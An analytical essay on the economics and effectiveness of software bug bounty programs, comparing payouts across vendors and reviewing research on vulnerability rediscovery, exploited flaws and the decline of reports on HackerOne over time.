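Hack the Pentagon cost $150,000. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, said that hiring an outside firm, the usual practice, would have cost more than $1 million (*'Hack the Pentagon' program reveals 138 security flaws*, 2016). His figure was an estimate for an audit that never took place, so nobody knows how many of the program's 138 flaws the audit would have found, or whether it would have found others.

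The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet David Dworken, the teenager who hacked the Pentagon* reports that the Defense Department had paid one vendor $5 million over three years, and the vendor found fewer than ten vulnerabilities. That is more than $500,000 per flaw, over 450 times the cost in the pilot. The ratio means little unless the vendor was examining similar websites and had no other duties.

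The saving may also have come largely from unpaid work. If the 1,410 participants spent an average of five hours each, they worked 7,050 hours for $71,200, or about $10 an hour. A consultancy charging $150 an hour would have billed $1.06 million for the same time. If those guesses are roughly right, the hunters cost less than a contractor but found flaws no faster.

### Recent payouts

Large companies now pay much more per accepted report than these early programs did. The table covers only rewards, and the amounts are not adjusted for inflation.

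| Program and period | Rewards | Accepted reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, about three years to 2013 | $580,000 | 501 | $1,160 |
| Firefox, about three years to 2013 | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 |
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | $71,200 | 138 | $520 |
| Average HackerOne program, per year, as of January 2019 | $84,000 | 156 | $540 |
| Meta, 2024 | $2.3 million | nearly 600 | $3,800 |
| Meta, 2025 to late November | $4 million | almost 800 | $5,000 |
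| Microsoft, July 2025 to June 2026 | $20 million | 2,531 | $7,900 |

Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, publishes the number of reports it rejects as well as the number it accepts. According to Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), the company received nearly 10,000 reports that year and paid for nearly 600. By late November 2025, it had received around 13,000 that year and accepted almost 800 (Meta, 2025). About 6% of reports were valid in both years. If each report costs $100 to check, checking all 13,000 adds about $1,600 to the cost of each valid one, on top of the average reward of $5,000.

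Meta's average reward rose by about 30% between the two years. The totals don't show whether hunters found more serious flaws or Meta paid more for the same kinds of flaw.

Microsoft's average payment, by contrast, seems to have fallen. For the year before the one in the table, Microsoft credited its hunters with helping to find more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities and paid them $17 million. That is at most $17,000 each, about twice the later figure, although a "potential vulnerability" may not be equivalent to an eligible report. Part of any fall probably came from the wider scope, since the 300 or so additional reports cost only about $2,700 each. eSecurity Planet also describes a sharp, AI-driven rise in reports in the second half of the year. A vendor can lower its average by buying more minor flaws, so a lower average isn't necessarily better value.

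Google paid $11.8 million to 660 people in 2024, according to Heise's *Google*. In 2025 the total rose by 45% and the number of people by 13%. Based on Google's report counts for its invitation-only events, it paid an average of about $5,700 per report in Tokyo, $4,900 in Las Vegas and $5,300 in Mexico City. Those counts cover all reports filed, so the cost per confirmed flaw was higher if Google rejected any.

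Google paid more than $3.7 million for Chrome vulnerabilities in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. That is about 19 times the annual rate in the browser study. The increase doesn't measure how much safer Chrome became or how many more flaws it contained, because the total depends partly on the size of rewards. A $10,000 reward was large in 2013, whereas Google (2025) lists a maximum of $250,000 for Chrome after its 2024 changes. More hunters, a larger browser or a wider scope would also raise the total. The total could also fall, because Google has announced lower rewards and bonuses for some Chrome and Android reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

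### Flaws that staff would have found anyway

A vendor can tell from its records how much it paid and how many real flaws were reported. To know what the program added, it would also need to know which of those flaws its own staff would have found anyway.

The cost of each additional flaw found through the program depends heavily on how many of the 501 Chrome flaws Google's staff would soon have found themselves. If they would have found half, each additional flaw cost about $2,320. If they would have found 90%, each cost about $11,600, almost as much as a flaw from an employee who finds one a month. The program would still have some value for the flaws staff would have found, because an earlier report gives attackers less time to use them.

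The Pentagon's pilot is slightly stronger evidence that bounties find flaws other testing misses, since previous penetration tests had found none of its 138 flaws. Still, a later test might have caught some of them, and others may have appeared on the websites after the earlier tests ended.

Atefi and colleagues say the benefits of bounty programs are hard to quantify, and *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) criticises earlier studies for relying on the number and severity of reports. Reports that duplicate bugs already filed by staff can help estimate these benefits, because they show where hunters and staff find the same flaws.

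## Which flaws stay hidden and which attackers find first

A vendor gains most from a bounty when a hunter reports a flaw that an attacker would soon have found. Nobody can observe whether an attacker would have found it, because the vendor fixes it first, so researchers use rediscovery, in which different people independently find the same flaw, as a substitute.

### Second finds in two browsers

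Atefi and colleagues collected security reports from the public bug trackers of Firefox and of Chromium, the open-source project that supplies most of Chrome's code. The Chromium data run from September 2008 to September 2022 and contain 25,358 valid reports. Outsiders sent 12,221 of them (48%), and Google's staff and automated tools produced the other 13,137. The Firefox data start in January 2012 and contain 6,066 valid reports, of which outsiders sent 1,837 (30%).

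Both trackers label duplicates and link each one to an earlier report. If the earlier report was itself a duplicate, the researchers followed the links back to the original. They removed repeat reports by the same person and second records that Mozilla had opened only because the first was incomplete. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least one other person had reported it.

They also separated flaws in stable releases, which the public uses, from flaws that affected only development releases, which mostly testers and hunters use.

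| | Chromium, stable | Chromium, development | Firefox, stable | Firefox, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws rediscovered | 8.63% | 4.26% | 9.27% | 12.37% |
| Outsiders who reported flaws | 1,297 | 198 | 413 | 285 |
| Average days to patch | 81 | 12 | 74 | 103 |

Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws are harder to find in stable releases than in development releases, because testers have already removed many of the easy ones. In Chromium, the rediscovery rate was twice as high in stable releases, but those releases had about 6.5 times as many outside reporters, and their flaws stayed open about 6.5 times as long. If rediscovery rose in proportion to both, the stable rate should have been more than 40 times the development rate. In Firefox, the two factors nearly cancel, since stable releases had more reporters but somewhat faster patches, and the stable rate was a quarter lower.

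The adjustment is rough because the number of people who reported a flaw leaves out everyone who searched and found nothing, and a few flaws that stay open for years can raise the average patching time. Only about half of the Chromium reports could be assigned to a release. Still, the gap in Chromium is so large that moderate errors in these figures wouldn't reverse the conclusion.

### Why most second finds come early

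The chance of rediscovery also changes with time. For each day t after the first report, Atefi and colleagues estimated it as

(unpatched flaws that someone reports again on day t) ÷ (all flaws still unpatched on day t).

The division matters because vendors patch a fifth of the flaws within five days, so a plain count of duplicates would fall even if the remaining flaws were just as easy to find as before. With this correction, the chance of rediscovery still falls steeply over the first days in both browsers. It then levels off, and second finds are rare but continue.

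A mixture of easy and hard flaws would produce this curve. Suppose a vendor knows of 100 unpatched flaws. Ten are easy, each with a 20% chance per day that someone else reports it, and 90 are hard, each with a daily chance of 0.05%. On the first day, the expected number of rediscoveries is 10 × 0.2 + 90 × 0.0005, or about two. After two weeks, other people have found nearly all the easy flaws, and the expected number has fallen to about 0.13 a day, even though no flaw has become harder to find. Half the hard flaws would still have only one finder after almost four years.

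The time a flaw in the tail has already stayed hidden is therefore of little use in predicting when someone will find it. Statisticians call such a process memoryless. Atefi and colleagues thought the tail looked roughly memoryless, and that the early peak came from a limited pool of easy flaws. Brady and colleagues' model of testing is based on the same mix of easy and hard flaws.

The early peak could have other causes. Hunters might save up flaws in development releases and report them once the code reached a better-paid stable release. The researchers looked for evidence that either vendor paid more for stable releases and found none. People may also tend to find flaws soon after programmers introduce them, because new features attract attention. In that case the peak would partly reflect timing and not only how hard the flaws are to find, but the study did not test this.

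*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a separate study of serious flaws, found a similar concentration. In both Chrome and Google's Android operating system, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within about a month of the first report. Only 10 of Chrome's 195 rediscovered flaws had a gap of more than six months between the first and second reports. Unlike the curve above, these figures are not corrected for patching, so part of the concentration comes from vendors fixing the flaws.

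Someone else is most likely to find a flaw in the first weeks after the vendor learns of it, so slow triage is most dangerous then. Herr and colleagues suggested that when two flaws are equally severe, vendors should first patch the one in software with the higher rediscovery rate.

### What staff and hunters each find

Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws reported by bounty hunters with those found by the vendor's staff, and found statistically significant differences in severity, programming language, type of mistake, affected part of the browser and affected release. The differences held in both browsers. They suggest that hunters don't mostly report what staff were about to find, so the value of a bounty doesn't lie mainly in speed.

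In Chromium, the most common mistake in internal reports, at 32.5%, was a memory boundary error, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. Outsiders most often reported expired pointers, where a program keeps using memory after giving it up. In Firefox, both groups reported boundary errors most often, but they found flaws in different parts of the browser. Staff reports most often involved the component that compiles JavaScript into machine code, while outside reports most often involved the one that represents the contents of web pages.

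Outsiders also paid more attention to the versions people use. About 79% of their Chromium reports affected stable releases, compared with 50% of internal reports. They submitted more reports of critical flaws than insiders did.

Some of the contrast arises because the groups examined different releases. Among stable releases alone, boundary errors were the most common mistake for both groups in Chromium as well. The overall distributions still differed, but with thousands of reports even a small difference is statistically significant.

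Tools may explain some of the rest. Google's ClusterFuzz system feeds junk data to Chrome until something crashes, then files a report automatically. This kind of testing will find a different mix of flaws than a person who reads code or thinks about how features interact. This difference is compatible with the case for bounties, since the vendor gets both kinds of search.

The figures make it unlikely that hunters simply repeat the internal team's work, which supports Brady and colleagues' case for using many testers. But we can't tell how many of the hunters' flaws the staff would have missed just by comparing the kinds of flaws each group found, because an internal team might find mostly boundary errors this year and mostly expired pointers the next.

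Critical flaws had the highest rediscovery rates in Chromium, which helps the vendor. Google patched them in an average of 28 days, so people had little time to find them again, but high rewards probably draw many hunters to the same targets. Low-severity flaws came next, ahead of moderate- and high-severity ones. Atefi and colleagues suggested that many of them are shallow and easy to spot. But Google also took an average of 114 days to patch them, so they may be no easier to find and were rediscovered more often because they stayed open longer.

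### The flaws attackers used

Atefi and colleagues looked for flaws that attackers had used, starting with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. They then searched the comments on each report for phrases such as "exploited in the wild". They found 37 exploited flaws in Chromium, about one for every 685 valid reports, and 18 in Firefox, one for every 337.

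All 37 Chromium flaws and 16 of the 18 Firefox flaws affected stable releases, compared with only 79% of the flaws outsiders reported in Chromium and about 58% in Firefox. This difference is unsurprising because an attacker gains little from breaking a test version that few people have installed.

The exploited flaws were also more severe. About 71% of those in Chromium were rated high, compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were rated critical, compared with 26%. These percentages match 25 of 35 flaws and 10 of 16, so a few exploited flaws probably had no severity rating. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the Firefox figure runs from about 39% to 82%. Attackers do seem to prefer critical flaws, but how strongly is very uncertain.

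Attackers and hunters did not clearly favour different types of mistake. Memory boundary errors were the most common exploited type in both browsers, and hunters reported many of them too. When the researchers compared exploited flaws with all others, they found no significant difference in type. But with 37 or 18 flaws spread over many types, the test could have detected only a very large difference. They couldn't run the test using outsiders' reports alone for comparison because too many categories were empty.

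One possible mismatch is in XPConnect, the part of Firefox that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal components. It was the component most often affected by exploited flaws, but outsiders seldom reported flaws in it. There were only 18 exploited flaws in total, so a few attacks by one group could explain this pattern. Mozilla might reasonably raise rewards for that component temporarily to see what gets reported, but it shouldn't redesign its whole reward table on this evidence.

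Comparing exploited and reported flaws has two larger problems. First, a flaw that a hunter reports and the vendor fixes before any attack never enters the exploited group. If hunters were extremely good at finding the flaws attackers want, the comparison would leave out their successes and show only their failures. Second, the list contains only attacks that somebody detected and recorded. The best attackers try to avoid detection, so the 55 flaws are a minimum count of what defenders missed and probably not a typical sample.

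Atefi and colleagues recommended that vendors steer hunters towards the types of flaws that attackers use and towards development releases. Attackers used flaws in stable releases, but a flaw in a development release will reach the public if nobody finds it first, and fixing it early means that no customer has to install an update. However, hunters would spend some of their time on flaws that staff were about to find, or that programmers would have removed by chance while changing the code.

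### Why estimates of rediscovery differ

Published rediscovery rates range from below 1% to 40%, largely because researchers counted different sets of flaws and allowed different lengths of time for someone else to find the same flaw.

| Study | Flaws counted | Second find recorded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws with a credited finder, 2002–2004 | Before the patch | 7.7% |
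| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, stable releases | In the bug tracker | 8.6% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, stable releases | In the bug tracker | 9.3% |
| Herr and colleagues | 1,798 serious Chrome flaws | In the bug tracker | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | 472 serious Firefox flaws | In the bug tracker | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | 352 serious Android flaws | In Google's records | 21.9% |
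| Herr and colleagues | 57 OpenSSL flaws | In published credits | 3.5% |
| Ablon | 207 privately held exploits | Public within 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon | The same exploits | Public within a year | 5.7% |
| Ablon | The same exploits | Public within 14 years | 40% |

Ozment used Microsoft's security bulletins, in which Microsoft sometimes thanks more than one person for the same flaw. He checked that these people had worked independently by reading their announcements or writing to them. He counted only flaws for which Microsoft had credited somebody. If the 106 uncredited flaws are included, the rate of independent rediscovery falls from 7.7% to 4.9%, though nobody knows how many of those 106 were also found by more than one person.

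Two of his cases show how much the length of the window matters. Microsoft received three independent reports of one flaw between May 6 and July 7, 2004, and released the patch six days later. It received the first report of another flaw around April 2002 and the second in August 2004. If Microsoft had patched that flaw within a year, the flaw would have been recorded as found only once. A vendor that repairs flaws quickly will therefore appear to have a low rediscovery rate.

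This may help explain the low figure for OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. Someone affiliated with the project told Herr and colleagues that the time between report and patch could be as short as seven days. The project's records were also incomplete. The 3.5% figure rests on two flaws out of 57, and recording one more duplicate among them would have raised it to 5.3%.

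Android's 21.9% has a different problem. The data cover only 17 months, starting in July 2015, around the time researchers announced a set of flaws in Stagefright, Android's media-handling code. One of them let an attacker take over a phone just by sending it a message. Other researchers then searched the same code, and several of the duplicates came from there. These finds were not fully independent, because the researchers all knew where to look. But attackers read the same announcements, so estimates of the danger should include duplicates found this way.

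Ozment had predicted such clusters, noting that the security-critical part of a product may be small and that news of a new kind of flaw leads many people to look for other examples. Between August and October 2004, researchers published 22 flaws in graphics libraries after that kind of software became a popular target.

Herr and colleagues counted only serious flaws (high or critical ones, plus medium ones for OpenSSL), whereas Atefi and colleagues counted flaws of all severities. In browsers, the most severe flaws had above-average rediscovery rates, which may partly explain why Herr and colleagues' figures are higher. Herr and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of their paper, which had counted some duplicates that ClusterFuzz generated from its own reports. The correction lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points each.

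On Bugcrowd, by contrast, the most severe flaws seem to be rediscovered less often. The platform told Herr and colleagues that people had rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws, but 28.1% and 25.8% of those in the next two severity levels. Bugcrowd's figures combine many organisations' programs, including private ones, so the rediscovery rate for a browser may be a poor guide to the rate in an ordinary company's program.

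### A private collection of exploits

All the studies so far rely on people who chose to report a flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* uses data from people who kept their finds secret. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about, and an exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability. Ablon and Andy Bogart, her colleague at the research institute RAND Corporation, obtained data on 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they called BUSBY. RAND treated the collection as a stand-in for what a government might hold.

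The researchers divided the 14 years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, they checked what share of the group's secret flaws had become public, removed those flaws and carried the rest forward with any new ones. The collision rate, which is the median of these shares, was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, 5.7% for one-year intervals and 40% when they treated the whole 14 years as one interval.

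Medians can't simply be added together, and the yearly shares varied a good deal. The security company Flashpoint quotes a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points around the yearly figure of 5.7%. A government that expected to lose 5.7% of its collection each year could lose none in one year and three times as much in another.

Herr and colleagues disputed the low rates. They found rediscovery rates within three months of the first report of 9.5% in Chrome and 20.2% in Android, 11 and 23 times RAND's 90-day figure. They pointed out that RAND's sample was small and that outsiders could not check it, while their own data were public. They also accepted that the two studies had asked different questions.

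The difference in samples probably explains most of the gap. A vendor's records contain the flaws that people found and reported, so many of them were easy to find. BUSBY searched for flaws useful in an attack, and its members were skilled enough to find some that few others would. More than half of its exploits were for closed-source products, whose code outsiders can't read. Much of the vendor data comes from open-source browsers that have bounties and that many people search for flaws.

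The two methods also record different events. A vendor's tracker includes a second report even if the public never hears about it, while RAND's data includes a second finder only when the flaw becomes public. If BUSBY and a foreign intelligence agency both knew about a flaw and kept quiet, the collision rate would not include that overlap. Ablon acknowledged that the ideal test would compare several private collections, and according to The Intercept (2017), the security scholar Jason Healey made the same criticism.

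One leak provides limited evidence of such an overlap. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency. Herr and colleagues counted five serious vulnerabilities in the leaked material, one of which had already appeared in someone else's attacks and been fixed. They warned against relying on this 20% rate because the five flaws may not be representative of the rest of the agency's collection.

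None of these figures measures the chance that an attacker will find a particular flaw. The vendor studies probably understate that chance over a flaw's whole life, and may overstate it for obscure software that few people examine. Rescorla's objection that patches help attackers is also weaker over a longer period. At RAND's one-year rate, reporting reduces harm only if secret attacks do more than about 17 times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication. At the 14-year rate, the threshold is only 1.5 times as much.

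### Flaws that last for years

BUSBY's flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after the group found them. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Some were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only those that had become public would have given too low a figure. Ablon and Bogart instead used Kaplan–Meier analysis, a method from medical research that also counts how long the remaining flaws had stayed secret so far.

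These lifetimes start when the group found each flaw, so the flaws themselves were older. Over 70% of the exploits took the group a month or less each to develop. An attacker could therefore spend a few weeks on an exploit and hope to use it for years.

The researchers found no characteristic that reliably separated long-lived flaws from short-lived ones. The Intercept reported that neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely used programs became public faster than others. Ablon attributed the lack of significant differences to limited data, so a larger collection might still reveal a pattern. The group held flaws in Google and Mozilla products, some of them probably while those companies were paying bounties. A bounty doesn't guarantee that hunters will find the flaws a skilled private team can.

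Long flaw lifetimes can support opposite policies. If a product contains so many flaws that two skilled teams rarely find the same one, reporting a single flaw protects its users only slightly. If flaws are few but hard to find, each report removes a larger part of what an attacker could use. A low collision rate fits both cases, so to distinguish them researchers would need to know whether people find fewer new flaws as they keep searching the same code.

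A flaw can survive for years without being difficult to find. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read data from a server's memory, went unnoticed for a little over two years. Then in 2014, Neel Mehta of Google and researchers at the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently within days of each other. Herr and colleagues note that OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so even this well-known rediscovery is missing from the project's data. The timing may have been a coincidence, or something may have drawn both to the same code.

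Log4Shell stayed hidden longer, for eight years. In 2013 the volunteers who maintain Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to record events, added a feature that could fetch data from other servers. An attacker could use it to run code on a machine just by getting the program to log a particular line of text, for example by typing it as the username in a login form. A member of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw in November 2021.

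The people who reported Heartbleed and Log4Shell were outsiders to the projects, but they worked at technology and security companies. Both flaws were in source code that anyone could read, yet no one reported them for years.

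## How search fades over time on HackerOne

Hunters choose where to spend their time, so a bounty program that drew hundreds of them in its first month may have very few two years later. Sophos names year-round attention as an advantage of a bounty over a penetration test, but an open program doesn't guarantee it. The dates of reports on HackerOne give some idea of how quickly the search slows.

Maillart and colleagues analysed 35 public HackerOne programs, using data up to February 2016. They found that discoveries fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since the program's launch. If a program receives 30 valid reports in its first week, this formula gives about ten in week 16 and five in week 100. The program would collect about 500 reports in its first year and 275 in its second.

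Most of the decline comes early. The rate of reports falls by two thirds between week 1 and week 16, but only by about a quarter between week 100 and week 200. A manager who multiplied the first three months' reports by four would expect about 800 in the first year, which is 60% too many. An old program still receives reports, but far fewer than a new one.

In Brady and colleagues' k/t rule, t is the number of tests. If t counted weeks instead, the rate in week 100 would be a hundredth of the rate in week 1. Reports on HackerOne fell more slowly than that, possibly because of new code and new hunters.

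Some programs didn't follow the pattern, including Twitter, whose rate stayed steady, and the Russian social network VKontakte. A large social network changes its software often and is well known to hunters, so new flaws and new hunters might arrive about as fast as the old ones run out. That is only a guess, and it doesn't explain why the rate fell at other large sites.

### Why hunters move on

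Maillart and colleagues also estimated that a hunter's expected payoff from staying in one program fell with each find, in proportion to the number of finds raised to the power −0.45. If the expected payoff is $1,000 for the first find, it is about $350 for the tenth. A hunter whose time costs $400 per attempt should therefore look for a seventh flaw but not an eighth.

Flaws found later in a program's life earned higher rewards on average, but not high enough to make up for the smaller chance of finding one. Rewards may have risen because the remaining flaws were more serious or because companies had raised their rates.

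The expected payoff rose slowly, in proportion to the number of programs raised to the power 0.19. By this estimate, it was about 1.5 times as high at the tenth program as at the first. It therefore makes sense for many hunters to move on even when the old program still contains flaws.

The study also found a limit to how many flaws one hunter can expect to find in a single program, which supports Brady and colleagues' case for using many testers. The size of the limit is unclear because the preprint gives it as 40 in the text and 400 in a caption.

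Across programs, the number of flaws found grew as the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds, and one with ten times as many had 12.6 times as many. Each hunter in a larger program found slightly more on average, which is surprising if hunters mostly compete for the same flaws. But a company with a huge website attracts more hunters and also has more flaws to find, so inviting twice as many people to a small shop's program wouldn't necessarily double its finds.

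### Competition from new programs

When new programs opened on HackerOne, existing ones received fewer reports. Maillart and colleagues concluded that new programs draw hunters away from existing ones. In their regression, though, launches affected older programs less than younger ones. Perhaps the hunters most willing to move had already left the older programs.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, objected that companies might join HackerOne because existing programs were receiving many reports. This could distort the estimate, but it would make launches and reports rise together, which would hide a drop in reports to existing programs rather than create the appearance of one.

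To get around the problem, Sridhar and Ng used the number of publicly reported data breaches in the previous nine months. A wave of breaches might persuade companies to start programs without directly changing how many flaws hunters find in existing ones. By this method, each additional program launched in a month was associated with 0.067 fewer valid reports for an existing program. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.22 to a gain of 0.09.

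New program launches had no statistically significant effect on the number of reports existing programs received, but the confidence interval includes a large effect. In a month with ten launches, an existing program might lose two reports or gain one, and the median program received only four a month. The method would also fail if news of breaches made hunters search harder everywhere. This result therefore makes the earlier finding less certain but doesn't refute it.

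Competition was certainly increasing. Walshe and Simpson counted 11 new public programs on HackerOne in 2013–2014 and 50 in 2018–2019. On Bugcrowd, the ten leading hunters had contributed to an average of 118 programs each, which fits the idea that productive hunters move between programs often. *Diversity or Concentration?*, a research poster based on HackerOne data, reports that hunters' strategies differ with their reputation, so an estimate for the average hunter may not describe beginners or top hunters well.

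### Decline on HackerOne, growth on Wooyun

In a 2015 study of HackerOne and Wooyun, then the leading platform in China, Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and Peng Liu had already found that reports declined over time. Companies chose whether to run a program on HackerOne, but hunters on Wooyun could report a flaw in almost any organisation's website, even if it had never asked for reports. Wooyun therefore covered about 70 times as many organisations as the 99 with public programs on HackerOne, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*.

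At a US Federal Trade Commission conference, Grossklags said the team had tested for trends in programs that had run for at least four months and received at least 50 reports (FTC 2016, transcript). Reports fell over time in most of the HackerOne programs and rose in most of the Wooyun ones.

They used the Laplace trend test, which compares the average date of the reports with the midpoint of the period. If a program runs for 24 months and reports arrive at a constant rate, their average date should be near month 12. Under the t^(−0.4) formula, the average would be month 9. With 50 reports, a gap of three months would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time.

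But a burst at launch can produce the same result without any later decline. If 15 of the 50 reports arrive in the first month and the other 35 are spread evenly over the two years, the average date is again close to month 9. Grossklags saw such bursts in the HackerOne data and suggested that hunters might have saved up flaws before the programs opened. If so, part of the decline came from hunters holding reports until they could be paid, rather than from a slowdown in finding flaws.

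Four of the six programs that Walshe and Simpson charted (Airbnb, Sony, Coinbase and PayPal) received many reports soon after launch, then slowed to a roughly constant rate of discovery. New programs could receive as many as 20 valid reports a day, compared with an average of 0.43 a day across all programs.

However, the charts show the running total of reports, which makes a slow decline in new reports hard to see. Under the t^(−0.4) formula, the total also rises in a nearly straight line after the first months. Six programs are too few to show which description is better, but both predict that a manager will be disappointed after the launch.

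### What a falling count means

Zhao, Grossklags and Liu took the decline on HackerOne as a sign of better security. Companies were offering money and still receiving fewer reports, so there were probably fewer flaws to find. They thought reports increased on Wooyun because organisations were badly prepared to handle them. Organisations did not respond to about a quarter of the flaws reported there.

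This explanation assumes that the amount of searching stayed about the same. Wooyun was gaining almost 200 hunters a month, compared with about 75 on HackerOne, so reports could have risen on Wooyun even if every website stayed as secure as before. Organisations on Wooyun also had no launch date to attract a crowd of hunters at the start. A falling count on HackerOne could mean that hunters had left for newer programs, as the estimates of expected payoff would predict. The comparison ended in 2016, when Wooyun shut down amid the arrests of several members.

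A third explanation is that hunters had already found the easy flaws. eWeek's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* describes a simulation by researchers from MIT, Harvard, Facebook and HackerOne in which rewards worked mainly by removing easy-to-find flaws. In that case the product is safer against an unskilled attacker, but a skilled one may still find as much as before. The simulation shows that this explanation is consistent, but not that it is what happened in real programs.

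If the software has improved, the company has less to worry about, but if the hunters have left, flaws may be building up with every new release. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know how many hours people spent searching, including those who found nothing. If the hours stayed the same while the finds fell, flaws had become scarcer or harder to find. If the hours fell too, the main cause was that people were searching less. Public program pages record reports but not failed searches.

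A company's software also changes as its bounty program ages. In two years, the company may rewrite its website, buy another firm or train its programmers better. An association between a program's age and the reports it receives therefore reflects these changes as well as the effect of hunters' attention.

### The larger private dataset

Public programs may be unusual because anyone can leave them for the next program that launches. Private programs have a smaller and steadier group of hunters, and they made up 79% of programs on HackerOne in the latest count Sridhar and Ng had. Public programs attracted 3.5 times as many hunters on average and received about ten times as many invalid reports.

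Sridhar and Ng analyzed more than 3,800 monthly observations from HackerOne's own records, covering August 2014 to January 2020. The programs had all started out private and paid cash rewards, and together they had received more than 50,000 valid reports. When Sridhar and Ng compared each program with itself at different ages, each additional month of age was associated with 0.128 fewer valid reports a month. Programs three quarters of the way up the age range therefore received 2.56 fewer reports a month than those one quarter of the way up.

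The loss of 2.56 reports a month is about a fifth of the average, which was about 13 reports per program each month (50,000 reports over 3,800 program-months). The same loss would be nearly two-thirds of the median, which was four. The average is higher because a few programs receive far more reports than the rest. Since the regression estimates an average effect, a fifth is probably closer to what happened in a typical large program, and the effect on a small one is hard to know.

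When Sridhar and Ng compared old programs with young ones, they found only 0.021 fewer reports for each month of age, a difference that was not statistically significant. Companies that joined HackerOne early may have attracted more reports from the start, which would hide a decline within each program. Comparing each program with itself over time avoids this problem.

The method also can't easily separate ageing from a change across the whole platform, because every program gets a month older each calendar month. If hunters were spread more thinly over a growing number of programs, or software was becoming more secure in general, reports to each program would fall in the same way. The regression includes a count of new launches, but this accounts for only part of the problem.

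The dataset still makes it unlikely that the decline was peculiar to 35 public programs in HackerOne's early years. But the regression accounted for only about 39% of the variation in monthly reports, even after allowing for permanent differences between programs. Sridhar and Ng had no reliable data on severity or scope, so they couldn't tell whether older programs were receiving fewer but more serious reports, or how much new code those programs had opened to hunters.

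More recent totals can't show whether individual programs fade, because a platform can grow even as each of its programs receives fewer reports over time. If ten programs opened every week and all of them followed the t^(−0.4) formula, the platform's total would keep rising indefinitely. A proper test would follow programs launched in the same month and compare their reports at the same ages.

A rise in reports during the pandemic suggests that the number of flaws found depends on hunters' free time as well as on how many flaws there are to find. HackerOne's *The 4th Annual Hacker-Powered Security Report* says that hunters reported 28% more vulnerabilities a month during lockdowns than immediately before. Companies were also moving more of their business online, and new programs were opening, so extra time was probably not the only cause. But any flaws that hunters found only because they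 had more time were presumably there before the lockdowns.

### A few hunters find most of the flaws

A few hunters find a large share of the flaws, so a program can fade when only a handful of them lose interest. In Walshe and Simpson's data, HackerOne's top 100 users had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 vulnerabilities, or 57%. The top five had submitted 7,121, about 1,400 each.

The 57% may be too high. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019) counted more than 120,000 valid vulnerabilities by August 2019, so the figure of 72,000 probably left out many private programs. If the leading hunters' totals included their private work, their share was closer to a third. Sridhar and Ng cite another estimate, in which the top 7% of hunters supplied nearly 40% of valid reports.

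Wooyun had the same kind of imbalance. In the data that Zhao, Grossklags and Liu collected, more than half of the hunters on both Wooyun and HackerOne had submitted only one report, while the top 100 averaged 147 each. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) also found a large gap in productivity on Open Bug Bounty, a platform that covers flaws in websites generally, and suggests that differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools explain much of it.

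*On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), by the security firm Trail of Bits, uses this pattern to argue that bounties offer most companies little. Citing *Fixing a Hole*, a study of the labour market for bugs by Ryan Ellis and colleagues, it says that a few hunters submit the most and the best reports and earn most of the money. HackerOne was then advertising more than 300,000 registered hunters, which is certainly a poor guide to how many skilled people will look at a particular product. But Trail of Bits has a commercial interest in the argument, because it sells security reviews that compete with bounties for the same budgets.

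The less productive hunters can still be useful if they find different things. Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* describes an analysis of three and a half years of Wooyun data by Zhao, Grossklags and Kai Chen. As the community grew, hunters reported more kinds of flaws in more websites. The researchers recommended doing more to attract newcomers as well as rewarding the most productive hunters. The growth in variety could partly come from having more reports, so it doesn't prove that newcomers find flaws the most productive hunters miss.

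When a few hunters send many of the reports, the number of reports is an unreliable measure of security. Suppose a program receives 40 valid reports a year and one hunter sends 15 of them. If that hunter takes a full-time job and stops reporting, reports fall by more than a third, even though the software hasn't changed. Managers can check for this by counting how many different people report flaws each month and how many are new to the program.

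### Getting hunters to come back

Managers can widen the scope, raise rewards for a while or invite selected hunters to an event. Sridhar and Ng conjectured that a wider scope might slow the decline because it gives hunters code that nobody has searched yet, but they had no measure of scope to test this. Companies are widening their programs, and HackerOne reported in 2025 that customers were rapidly adding AI systems to the products hunters may test.

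The additional reports from Microsoft's wider scope are evidence that hunters respond to new targets, but they don't show that hunters returned to the old ones. A company can check this by separately counting reports on products that were already in scope. If those don't increase, the wider scope has only produced another burst of reports like the one at launch, without renewing the search of the original products. Hunters might even leave those products for the new ones.

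Higher rewards are the most obvious way to make an old program competitive with a new one. After nearly 600 hunters took part in its own program in 2015, HackerOne announced a new minimum bounty of $10,000, but the announcement isn't evidence of what the change achieved. Google's program provides better evidence, since Wang and colleagues found that reports rose after Google increased its rewards in July 2024.

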